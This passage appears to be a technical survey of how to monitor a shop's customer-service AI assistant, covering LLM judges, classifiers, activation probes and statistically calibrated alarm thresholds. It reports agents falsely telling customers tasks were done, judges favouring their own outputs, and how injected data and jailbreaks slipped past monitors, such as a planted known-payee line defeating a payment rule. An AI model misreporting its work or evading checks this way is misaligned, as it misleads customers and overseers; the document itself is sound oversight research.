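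*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that a judge limited to the supplied material cannot check the state of the outside world, such as whether a database record exists, or a fact that appears neither in the material nor in what the judge's model learned in training. The paper surveys judges that gather their own evidence before deciding. The shop's judge, for example, could fetch the current returns policy from the policy database, or look up the order instead of trusting the message about it. This takes more calls and gives the judge access to live systems. In the survey's comparison of five such judges, the gains were uneven, although the benchmarks mostly tested agreement with preferences rather than the ability to find missing evidence.

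The outside check matters because agents sometimes falsely claim success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 1,730 failed runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In 616 of them, the agent told the customer that it had completed an action when it had not. These false claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Other differences between the tasks may also have contributed to the gap.

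Advani then asked five LLM judges to tell false successes from real ones, using five different prompts. He measured their performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. Runs that contained phrases such as "has been processed" got completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, whether or not the task had succeeded. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. But a lookup in the shop's database would show whether the task had succeeded, without anyone having to judge the wording.

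#### Biases

A bias is a judge's tendency to favor answers with a feature that is irrelevant to the rubric. Soumik measured several biases using pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The score for each bias is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer with the feature, minus the share in which it chose the other answer.

| Feature | Lowest score among the five judges | Highest score |
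|---|---|---|
| Formatting such as headings and bullet points | +0.10 (GPT-4o) | +0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Greater length | −0.12 (Claude Sonnet 4) | +0.44 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

Two people who looked at 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The order of the two answers hardly mattered, with scores no larger than 0.04. The warning in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that models overwhelmingly prefer the first answer seems out of date for the models Soumik tested.

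An evaluator of live traffic usually reads one reply at a time, so the order of answers cannot affect its verdict, but formatting could. If the shop's developers made the assistant use bullet points, its pass rate might rise without its answers improving. Soumik's scores come from comparisons, so they do not measure how much formatting would affect a pass-or-fail verdict.

Judges can also favor their own work, even on precise rubric items. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used yes-or-no items that code could check, and compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On a coding benchmark, most judges were more lenient with themselves. GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to pass its own failures, but it was also the most accurate judge there,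 at 97%, so the ratio reflects few mistakes. On simple instructions such as "no commas", the bias was statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges. On the coding benchmark, the bias extended to models from the same family, so the shop has a reason to choose a judge from a different developer than its assistant's.

#### Panels of judges

Several judges voting together reduce self-preference, as Pombal and colleagues found, but do not remove it. A panel also adds less information than its size suggests, because the judges tend to be wrong about the same cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as a panel of nine. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the usual formula is

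effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ].

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 ÷ 4.13). With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.391). All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate. Choosing judges from different developers should therefore reduce shared errors, but choosing more accurate judges may make their remaining errors more alike.

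### Safeguard classifiers

A safeguard classifier takes a message, alone or with its reply, and estimates whether the text breaks a policy. Many are small language models trained to generate a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The software can use the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe" as the score, without waiting for any written reasoning. The service's operator chooses the score at which to act.

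Some classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, apply a fixed policy, a list of hazard categories learned in training. This suits harms that many services share, but no general list will include the shop's rule that opened headphones can be returned only if they are faulty. Other classifiers, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, take the policy as input along with the text, so the shop could write its own rule and change it without training a new model. gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about the policy before it gives a label, which makes it closer to an LLM judge in both speed and method.

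DynaGuard is another model that takes a supplied policy. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, tested it on simulated retail and airline agents. Agents running on open-weight models followed the policies 38% of the time without a guard and 74% with DynaGuard. But with Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, the share of tasks that the agent completed within the policy fell from 26% without a guard to 10% with DynaGuard.

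In one retail case, a customer asked to return a camera and gave her order number. The shop's policy required the agent to confirm her identity first, but the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without doing so. DynaGuard did not prevent this. The lookup would have been fine after an identity check, and a classifier that looks for bad content can easily overlook a missing step.

A classifier does not have to be a language model. Advani also trained simple classifiers that count words and word pairs, giving more weight to rare ones. Each took about a millisecond per run. On tau2-bench tasks absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 at separating false successes from real ones, against 0.65 for the best LLM judge. At the same number of flags, they found four to eight times as many false successes.

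The classifiers had one advantage in this comparison because they learned from labelled runs of the same benchmark and the judges did not. Advani also produced the labels partly by searching for phrases in the agent's last message, so a classifier that counts words might only have rediscovered those phrases. He tested this by hiding the 30 most important ones, and AUROC fell by only 0.001 on a random split of the data. With a few hundred confirmed failures, the shop could train a similar classifier and use it to choose which conversations to examine more closely.

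Cheaper classifiers may make the same mistakes as an LLM judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with Jev, which returns a label and probability without text, and with a similar model from another vendor. The two kinds of evaluator tended to be wrong about the same cases, so sending the classifiers' doubtful cases to an LLM judge brought only small gains.

### Signals from the assistant's own model

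#### Probes

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. To train one, developers run labelled examples through the model, save the activations from one layer, and adjust the probe's weights until its scores match the labels.

In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, described how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version multiplies the activations of each token by a set of weights and averages the results:

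score = (1/n) Σ w · x<sub>j</sub>

Here n is the number of tokens, x<sub>j</sub> is the list of activations for token j, and w is the list of learned weights. The software flags the request if the score is above a threshold. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so the only extra work is this small calculation.

Averaging token scores works badly on long inputs. Suppose a user hides a 100-token attack in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, and the probe gives each attack token a score of +5 and every other token −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest score instead would reveal the attack, but a long prompt also has many harmless tokens that can score highly by chance. Two probes that used the maximum flagged 44% and 82% of ordinary long prompts.

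As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average within each window, and uses the highest average as the score. They trained it only on short prompts and short conversations. The table compares it with two simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as an LLM judge.

| | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Newly generated jailbreaks missed |
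|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The new probe design solved most of the problem with long inputs, but not the problem with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) or with attacks that build up over several turns. An attention-weighted probe can also learn to handle long inputs if its training data include them, but including them made training 22 times as expensive.

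Kramár and colleagues summarise each method with a weighted error rate, which is 2.6% for the selected probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are much lower than the shares of attacks the methods miss, because a false flag on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense for a service where nearly all requests are harmless.

They also combined the two methods in a cascade. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and otherwise sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of requests went to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. One version of the cascade did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. This is a better result than the cascades of classifiers and judges achieved, possibly because a probe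 uses different evidence from a judge that reads the text, so the two may make different mistakes.

A probe is fitted to one model's activations, so a model update can break it. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an organisation that uses a model through an outside provider normally lacks.

#### Running probes on live traffic

A server usually processes many users' requests together, so the software has to work out which activations belong to which request at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that does this. For each probe, the operator lists the layers and tokens to read and chooses whether the probe runs inline or asynchronously.

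An inline probe can stop a reply before the model generates the next token. The operator can set a time limit for the probe and choose whether the reply continues or stops if the probe exceeds it. On vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, however, at least one more token may appear before a stop takes effect, and waiting for a slow probe delays every request in the same batch.

An asynchronous probe reads activations from a queue while the model keeps running. If the probe falls behind, the operator has to choose between losing data and slowing the model down. Khatri tested both options with a deliberately slow probe. When the queue discarded data, the model kept its speed, but the probe read only about half of the activations. When the queue made the model wait instead, the probe read all of them, but the model's output fell by 53%.

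Eight ordinary inline probes, each a small neural network, added only 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7% of the time the model needed to generate it. But the model was GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, running on a laptop processor. Khatri did not measure the delay on the graphics processors that companies use for large models, where each token takes much less time and the same delay would be a larger share of it.

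#### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it gets the same question several times. The software samples perhaps ten answers, with some randomness in the choice of words, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "You have 30 days" and "Returns are open for a month" would probably go together, while "You have 14 days" would start a new group. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

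H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

Suppose seven answers give 30 days, two give 14 days and one gives 60 days. Then H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), which is about 0.80. If all ten had different meanings, H would be ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten agreed, H would be 0, a perfect score, even if they were all wrong because the assistant retrieved the shop's old returns policy every time.

Farquhar and colleagues made the method widely known in a 2024 *Nature* article. They intended it to catch arbitrary errors, where the model gives a different wrong answer on each attempt, and did not expect it to find consistent ones. They tested models such as Llama 2, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems. The later evidence on judges is a reason for caution about consistent errors, because if nine different models can all be wrong about the same item, ten samples from a single model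 can easily agree on a mistake.

Entropy can also be high when every answer is good, as when ten replies to "Which kettle would you recommend?" name ten different kettles. The score describes the question rather than the individual reply, so it is 0.80 both for the customer who was told 60 days and for the seven who would have been told 30.

Generating ten extra answers for each of the shop's daily conversations would take a lot of computation, because it would mean a million answers a day plus the comparisons between them. Using the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words as a warning signal needs less computation, but those probabilities depend on wording as well as meaning.

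### Temporal rules over labelled events

Runtime verification can check a rule such as "an order may be placed only if the user confirmed and the cart has not changed since". In temporal logic, the formal language for statements about the order of events, this becomes

always (order → (not cart_changed since confirmed)).

The monitor needs to store only whether an order is currently permitted. A confirmation grants permission, which lasts until the cart changes.

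| Step | Event | Label | Is an order permitted now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant adds a kettle to the cart | cart_changed | No |
| 2 | The customer agrees to the purchase | confirmed | Yes |
| 3 | The assistant adds a toaster at the customer's request | cart_changed | No |
| 4 | The assistant calls the ordering tool | order | No, so this is a violation |
| 5 | The customer agrees to both items | confirmed | Yes |
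| 6 | The assistant calls the ordering tool | order | Yes |

At step 4, the customer has confirmed a different purchase from the one being attempted, so an inline monitor would block the call. The order at step 6 should still go through. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, points out that this requires distinguishing attempted actions from completed ones. A monitor that treats the blocked attempt as a permanent violation would also reject the valid order.

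Given the same labels, the logic always reaches the same verdict. The labels are less reliable. Code can read changes to the cart and orders from the tool calls, but customers usually give confirmation in writing. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) looked for confirmations in 1,980 recorded runs of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. None of tau-bench's 26 tools recorded an approval, but in 52.5% of the runs the customer gave explicit permission in a message before the agent changed any data.

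If a model labels each turn with 98% accuracy and its errors are independent, it has a 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 67%, chance of labelling all 20 turns of a conversation correctly. In about a third of such conversations, the monitor would apply an exact rule to at least one wrong label.

Many of those errors would not affect the verdict. A false confirmation at turn 3 has no effect if the cart changes at turn 5. Only the labels between the last change to the cart and the order matter. If there are three such turns, the chance that all three are labelled correctly is about 94%. A missed confirmation there would block an authorised order, and a false one would let an unauthorised order through. Whoever writes the rule also has to decide how to treat messages such as "Yes, but make it the red one", which both confirms and requests a change.

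Ferrando's general condition for an exact verdict is that any two histories the monitor cannot distinguish must have the same correct verdict. If the monitor receives only the word "confirmed", it cannot tell whether the customer confirmed the kettle or something else. Ferrando also notes that a model's claim that an action is approved is not evidence that it was. The label should therefore come from the customer's message rather than the assistant's summary of it.

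#### How well rules work on agent traces

Mohammadi tested an eight-rule program and LLM judges on the same 400 support-desk runs. The rules caught every fault of four types but none of the other two types, calls to the wrong tool and invented promises in the reply. They found 67% of all faults, compared with 86% for the step-by-step judge, and neither raised any false alarms. Mohammadi later added a rule that required the tools to run in a set order. It caught all 50 wrong-tool faults. However, on a separate set of runs by a real language-model agent, it flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. The real agent often took the steps in a different order from the script.

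Kekatos and colleagues applied five rules to runs that other researchers had recorded on AgentDojo, a security benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions in emails and other data can make an agent do something harmful. The rules had the same form as the shop's, requiring approval before a risky action such as a payment or a deletion. On runs by GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs.

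These rules did little more than flag risky types of action, because the AgentDojo traces contain no approvals. A list of suspicious tool names would have given the same verdicts. A more specific rule for the banking tasks flagged a payment only if the payee had never appeared in the account data. It falsely flagged 24% of harmless runs, compared with 44% for the general payment rule, but detected 70% of successful attacks instead of 79%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs by GPT-4o, but false flags also fell across all the models in the benchmark.

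The more specific rule created a new weakness. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to the data the agent read, presenting the attacker as a known payee, and 94% of the payments the rule had flagged then passed. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent itself had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule flagged the same attacks and harmless runs as before.

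In their study, the labelling program searched tool names for "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, and wrongly matched "Slack". Fixing this and a similar mistake raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. In a separate check of 54 tool names, the program's labels exactly matched a person's for 47.

Kamath and colleagues compared rule-based systems with DynaGuard on the retail and airline tasks. With open-weight models, agents followed the policies 82% of the time under AgentSpec, an existing rule system, and 100% of the time under the team's own system, Agent-C. When the agent proposes a call that breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another. It can also query the shop's records, for instance to check that a refund goes to the original payment method. This design guarantees full compliance if the formal rules express the written policy correctly. Agent-C also raised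 the share of retail tasks that Qwen3-32B completed within the policy from 26% to 53%, so its strict enforcement did not reduce task completion as DynaGuard's did.

Rules and text classifiers can also work together. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, simulated an agent that plans medical evacuation flights. In one scenario, the cargo field looks harmless, but the written description mentions ammunition, which a protected medical flight may not carry. Their system combines a check of the text with rules about locations and the order of events. Each check can return a definite or provisional yes or no, so an uncertain result from the text classifier cannot produce a definite refusal. The shop's monitor could treat an unclear "go on then" as a provisional confirmation and have the assistant ask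 the customer once more before placing the order.

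## From a score to an alarm or a blocked reply

Many evaluators produce a number, such as a 0.83 probability that a reply breaks the returns policy. The shop then has to choose the score at which it acts, called a threshold, and what it does at that point. It can set several thresholds, for example to send a conversation to a reviewer at a moderate score and block the reply at a high one.

| Response | When the verdict has to arrive | Cost of a false alarm |
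|---|---|---|
| Log the score | Any time | Almost nothing |
| Send the conversation to a person | While the shop can still put things right | About two minutes of staff time |
| Ask a stronger evaluator | Before the shop acts on the case | One more model call, and a wait if the check is inline |
| Have the assistant revise its reply | Before the reply goes out | A longer wait, and perhaps a worse reply |
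| Block the reply or action | Before it takes effect | A customer who gets no help |
| Withdraw the assistant | Before many more customers meet the fault | No assistant for anyone |

A revise-and-retry gate, such as the one Netflix uses, needs a limit on the number of attempts. Suppose the assistant cannot answer a question correctly, and the evaluator misses 20% of bad replies. If the evaluator's errors are independent, a bad reply has a 49% chance of getting through within three attempts.

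Some tools automate the more drastic responses. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes GOVLLM, an open-source tool for monitoring compliance with European rules. The operator sets a minimum score for each criterion, and a model that falls below any of them stops receiving requests, even if its overall score is good. When several judges' scores for the same reply differ too much, the tool refers the reply to a person. In one test, one judge scored a reply 0 and another scored it 1. Disagreement is a useful reason for review, but it cannot reveal errors that all the judges share. Dussert has not tested automatic suspension on live traffic.

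### What a false alarm and a miss cost

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives two ways to choose a threshold t. If the operator knows the costs, it can choose the threshold that maximises

b·R₁(t) − c·R₀(t) − C(t).

Here R₁ is the share of bad cases that set off an alarm, R₀ is the share of good cases that do, and C is the cost of running the monitor. The weight b combines the value of catching a bad case with how common bad cases are, and c combines the loss from a false alarm with how common good cases are.

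The shop's evaluator catches 800 defective conversations a day and wrongly flags 2,970 good ones. Blocking everything it flags is worthwhile only if a catch saves more than 3.7 times what a false block costs. If a wrongly blocked customer costs £4 in staff time, blocking is worthwhile for a false refund promise that would cost the shop £60, but not for a slightly brusque reply.

The same costs give a threshold for a single case. The shop should block a reply when the probability of a defect is above 4 ÷ (4 + 60), or about 6%. The threshold is low because a miss costs 15 times as much as a false alarm. The rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, and with many classifiers, cases that score 0.06 are defective much more or less often than 6% of the time.

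Gao's other approach is to set a limit on false alarms and catch as many bad cases as possible within it. This avoids deciding how bad each error is, although someone still has to choose the limit.

A low average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes safeguards against requests for help with dangerous weapons. The safeguards wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% of those from an expert-level one. Larger classifiers generally did better, but a chemist using the early version could have had many legitimate questions flagged even if the overall rate was low. The shop should check its false-alarm rate separately for complicated returns, where correct replies may look unusual.

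### Which checks run inline

A check should run inline if it can prevent harm that would be hard to undo and can finish before the customer gives up. Checking that the customer has confirmed an order meets both conditions, because it takes almost no time and can stop a payment. A check that reads the whole conversation for signs of frustration can run later.

Cost then limits how much traffic each check covers. Evaluating a random 2% sample instead of every conversation would cut the shop's bill for Claude Sonnet 4 from $1,500 a day to $30. The sample would contain about 20 of the day's 1,000 defective conversations, which is enough to detect a large rise in failures over several days but leaves nearly all the affected customers without a repair.

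A cascade can check all the traffic with less compute than running a large classifier on every exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used one for its weapons safeguards. A small classifier screened every exchange and sent about 10% to a larger one that used three times as much compute. If the large classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so reducing the second stage's compute would save little.

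The final version therefore used a linear probe as the first stage and combined a probe with a separate classifier in the second. It cost less than a fortieth as much as an earlier system that ran a single large classifier on every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues also tried it in shadow deployment, where the software evaluates live traffic but does not act on the verdicts, and it flagged 0.05% of traffic. The first generation of these safeguards had refused 0.38% and added 23% to computing costs.

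The first stage in this design never blocks anything by itself, so many false flags are acceptable. Suppose the shop's first stage flags 95% of defective conversations and 10% of good ones, and its second stage confirms 90% of the defects it receives and 2% of the good conversations. The cascade would catch 855 defects a day with 198 false alarms, for a precision of 81%. In practice the result would probably be worse, because the second evaluator is more likely to flag a good conversation if the first one did. The 50 defects that the first stage misses never reach the second. Kramár and colleagues accepted an additional risk in their cascade for Gemini by letting the probe also flag a request without a check by the larger model.

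Like Amazon's Bedrock filters, Anthropic's classifiers check a reply while the model is still writing it. They read the reply together with the user's message. A reply about "food flavourings" may look harmless on its own, even if the user's message defined the term as code for dangerous chemicals.

### Late and unreadable verdicts

When an inline check times out, the software can fail open, which lets the reply through, or fail closed, which holds it. Khatri recommends failing open for quality checks and failing closed where an unchecked output is worse than an incomplete one.

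Suppose the shop's check times out on 500 conversations a day. If 1% are defective, failing open lets through five defects, four of which the evaluator would have caught. Failing closed interrupts 495 good conversations to stop those five. For most replies, failing open is the better choice. The shop can hold a payment and retry the check, because a few seconds' delay does little harm.

This calculation assumes that timeouts happen at random. Long conversations are more likely to time out, and they may also contain more errors. An attacker might also send a very long message to avoid the check. The shop should measure the defect rate among timed-out cases separately.

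If a check keeps timing out, every customer waits for the full time limit for no benefit. A circuit breaker, a common device in server software, normally stops calling a component after repeated failures. In Khatri's library, five consecutive timeouts or errors trigger a warning and return the probe to its default mode. But that mode has no time limit, so a probe that hangs could still delay replies.

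LLM judges can also return output that the software cannot read. Dussert asked four small models to answer checklists with "true" or "false" in a fixed data format. On two of the 49 cases, one model answered in prose when the questions were reordered, although it had used the correct format for the same cases before. Letting another model reason at length before answering produced more malformed output without improving its accuracy.

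The software can ask again once or twice, but if it still gets no usable verdict, it should record "no verdict" rather than a pass. Otherwise, a broken evaluator would make the assistant appear to improve. A correctly formatted reply can also contradict itself. Dussert found verdicts of "true", meaning compliant, next to written reasons that described a violation. A simple search can flag such contradictions for a reviewer, although Dussert's version also matched harmless phrases such as "no unexplained acronyms".

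### A threshold for a whole conversation

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checks, as it does with the number of messages and claims. At 5% per check, it reaches 40% after ten checks if the errors are independent. If they aren't, Gao notes, it could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. The shop therefore needs to set its threshold using whole conversations.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, propose a simple way to do this. After each step t, an evaluator gives a safety score s<sub>t</sub>, where a higher score means safer. A step could be a token, a line of reasoning or a whole reply. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where

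s<sub>t</sub> < λ,

and λ is the same threshold at every step. A safe conversation causes a false alarm if its lowest score is below λ, so only the lowest score matters for calibration.

To choose λ, the shop collects n safe conversations with trusted labels. For any candidate λ, let R̂(λ) be the share of them that the monitor would flag. Conformal risk control, a statistical method for limiting an average error rate, selects the largest λ for which

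[n ÷ (n + 1)] × R̂(λ) + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the target false-alarm rate. If the monitor flags k of the n conversations, this simplifies to (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 99 safe conversations and a target of 5%, (k + 1) ÷ 100 must not exceed 0.05, so the monitor may flag at most four of them. Suppose the five lowest minimum scores are 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.22. The shop sets λ at 0.22, so the monitor flags only the first four. If a live conversation scores 0.93, 0.71, 0.20 and 0.64, the monitor raises an alarm at the third step, because 0.20 is below λ. The higher score at the fourth step does not cancel the alarm.

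The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new conversation. If that conversation is safe and resembles the calibration conversations, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It causes an alarm only if that score is among the five lowest, which has a 5% chance. The correction matters more with 100 calibration conversations, because flagging five of them would be exactly 5%, but the formula still allows only four.

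#### A stronger guarantee

Conformal risk control limits the average false-alarm rate over all the calibration sets the shop might have collected. The shop has only one set, and the rate resulting from that set may exceed the limit. In the example with 99 independent conversations, the true false-alarm rate has about a 44% chance of being above 5%.

Schirmer and colleagues also offer a high-probability version. The shop calculates an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate for each threshold λ and chooses the largest λ whose bound is within the target. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than 5%. This guarantee requires a lower threshold, so the monitor catches fewer unsafe conversations. Under Gao's exact rule, the monitor could flag only one of the 99 calibration conversations instead of four, and under Schirmer and colleagues' more cautious bound it could flag none.

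Neither version guarantees that the monitor will catch anything. In one of Gao's tests, a probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe action. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would raise too many false alarms for an operator to use.

#### When calibration data stop resembling live traffic

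Both guarantees assume that the calibration and live conversations are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. A new product range, a changed prompt or a public holiday could break this assumption at the shop. The high-probability guarantee also requires the conversations to be independent. Ninety-nine conversations from ten customers with the same complaint would contain much less information than 99 unrelated ones.

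Gao's results show that a confidence bound on the false-alarm rate can fail even within a single benchmark. On the security benchmark AgentDojo, the calibration and test cases involved different user tasks. The bound for one probe was 8.9%, but the probe flagged 18.7% of the test cases that contained safe attempts. If the two sets had come from the same population, the chance of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%. Each case covered ten attempts at the same task, so these are not false-alarm rates for single runs.

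### E-valuator's sequential test

A single threshold ignores everything except the latest score. With λ at 0.22, ten successive scores of 0.25 would never cause an alarm, although together they might be strong evidence of failure. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, propose a test that accumulates evidence across steps. It compares how likely the sequence of scores so far would be in a run that will fail and in one that will succeed:

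M<sub>t</sub> = p(scores so far | failure) ÷ p(scores so far | success).

The test raises an alarm when M<sub>t</sub> exceeds 1/α, where α is the target false-alarm rate. For a 5% rate, the limit is 20. Similarly, a player who starts a fair betting game with £1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. The chance of a false alarm therefore stays at or below α however many times the software checks the run.

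The true probabilities are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a small classifier for each step to estimate the chance of success from the scores so far. Suppose 90% of runs succeed, but after three steps the classifier gives one run only a 30% chance. The odds of failure have risen 21-fold, from 1:9 to 7:3, so M<sub>t</sub> is 21 and the test raises an alarm.

Errors in the classifiers can break the guarantee. A second version, E-valuator-PAC (for "probably approximately correct"), therefore uses successful calibration runs to choose the limit. It records the highest value of M<sub>t</sub> in each run and sets a limit that, with high probability, few successful runs will exceed. This version needs more data, and the minimums are given next.

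| Method | What it limits | Safe sequences for a 5% limit | Safe sequences for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Average false-alarm rate | 19 | 999 |
| High-probability threshold | The chosen threshold's rate, with 95% confidence | 59 | 2,995 |
| E-valuator-PAC, with the settings in its experiments | Average false-alarm rate | 116, plus data for the classifiers | 10,230, plus data for the classifiers |

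With so few sequences, the threshold has to be strict enough to flag none of them, so a practical calibration set would be larger. As the last column shows, a 5% limit would allow the shop 4,950 false alarms a day, while a 0.1% limit would allow 99.

### How the two methods compare

Schirmer and colleagues first tested the monitors on step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, solved 26%. A separate model, trained to check mathematical reasoning, scored each step. All the monitors used the same scores, with target false-alarm rates from 5% to 50%.

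Both single-threshold methods kept false alarms within their targets. The original form of E-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions, probably because its probability estimates were imperfect, but it also had the highest sensitivity at those targets. E-valuator-PAC stayed within the targets and had about the same sensitivity as the high-probability threshold. Conformal risk control caught more wrong solutions than the high-probability threshold, as expected from its weaker guarantee.

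The second set of tests covered harmful conversations. On FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges, the scores came from a small model trained on similar data to detect harm as the text appears. The single-threshold methods had the highest power, close to 1. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, the scores came from Llama Guard. E-valuator-PAC had the highest power there, but no method reached 0.8. All the monitors kept false alarms within their targets on both datasets, so the quality of the scores probably mattered more than the choice of statistical method.

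The single thresholds also raised their alarms earlier. In the mathematical tests, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, while the E-valuator methods flagged them much later. But Schirmer and colleagues measure detection delay only on the unsafe sequences that a monitor catches, which can make a monitor that catches more look slower. Suppose one monitor catches 50 bad runs at the halfway point, and another catches the same 50 at the same time, plus 30 more at the very end. The second monitor's average delay is 69% instead of 50%, although it is no slower on the runs that both catch.

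Sadhuka and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single threshold caught fewer failed runs than E-valuator. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they allowed a 40% false-alarm rate. E-valuator caught 78% of failed runs with 31% false alarms, while a single threshold with the same kind of guarantee caught 36% with 12%. The single threshold's false-alarm rate was far below the limit, perhaps because some of the evaluators wrote their probabilities as text. If many runs have the same round number as their lowest score, a small change in the threshold can flag all of them at once. On mathematical problems with a 30% false-alarm limit, E-valuator stopped failed runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods.

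Neither paper shows which method the shop should use, since even their lowest target of 5% is far too high for the shop. A single threshold is easier to calibrate and explain, so it is a sensible starting point. The shop could then test on its own conversations whether E-valuator catches more defects with the same number of false alarms.

Schirmer and colleagues also tried scoring each step by the probability Mistral assigned to the step's least likely token, which takes less compute than running a separate checking model. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, power fell from over 0.9 with the checking model to about 0.5 with this score.

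If the shop is more worried about missed detections than false alarms, it can instead calibrate on unsafe conversations and choose the smallest λ that keeps misses within a target. False alarms may then become very common. Schirmer and colleagues write that E-valuator cannot limit misses this way, but Sadhuka and colleagues point out that swapping the two hypotheses in their test would do so.

#### Warnings before an agent fails

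An alarm for an agent is most useful if it comes before the mistake has consequences. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network to predict failure from the steps an agent has taken so far. The researchers set the alarm threshold using successful runs, aiming for 10% false alarms. Across four benchmarks, the network caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs on average.

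In one run, an agent tried to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. It repeated several repairs but left the phone on a 2G network, and handed the problem over unsolved at step 20. The monitor raised its first alarm at step 13, when someone could still have changed the network setting.

The operator can choose how far ahead the monitor should predict. Training it to predict failure at any later point, rather than within a few steps, gave the earliest warnings. On some benchmarks, however, a monitor that looked further ahead caught a smaller share of failures, because many early steps in a failed run look just like those in a successful one.

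Huang and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, to predict failure within three steps on a sample of 200 unfinished runs. It did far worse than the trained monitor, but it had no labelled examples to learn from. It would also need a model call after every step, which the trained monitor does not need once it is running.

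## Testing the evaluator against human judgement

The shop can calculate its evaluator's sensitivity and specificity only if it knows which conversations are defective. People have to read and label some conversations so that the shop can compare the evaluator's verdicts with their labels. Labelling takes a lot of staff time, and defects the evaluator missed are hard to find among tens of thousands of unflagged conversations.

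### How trusted labels are made

Labelling starts with a written guideline that defines each defect and gives examples of what does and doesn't count as one. The shop's guideline might list promising a 60-day return period as a defect, and calling 30 days "about a month" as acceptable.

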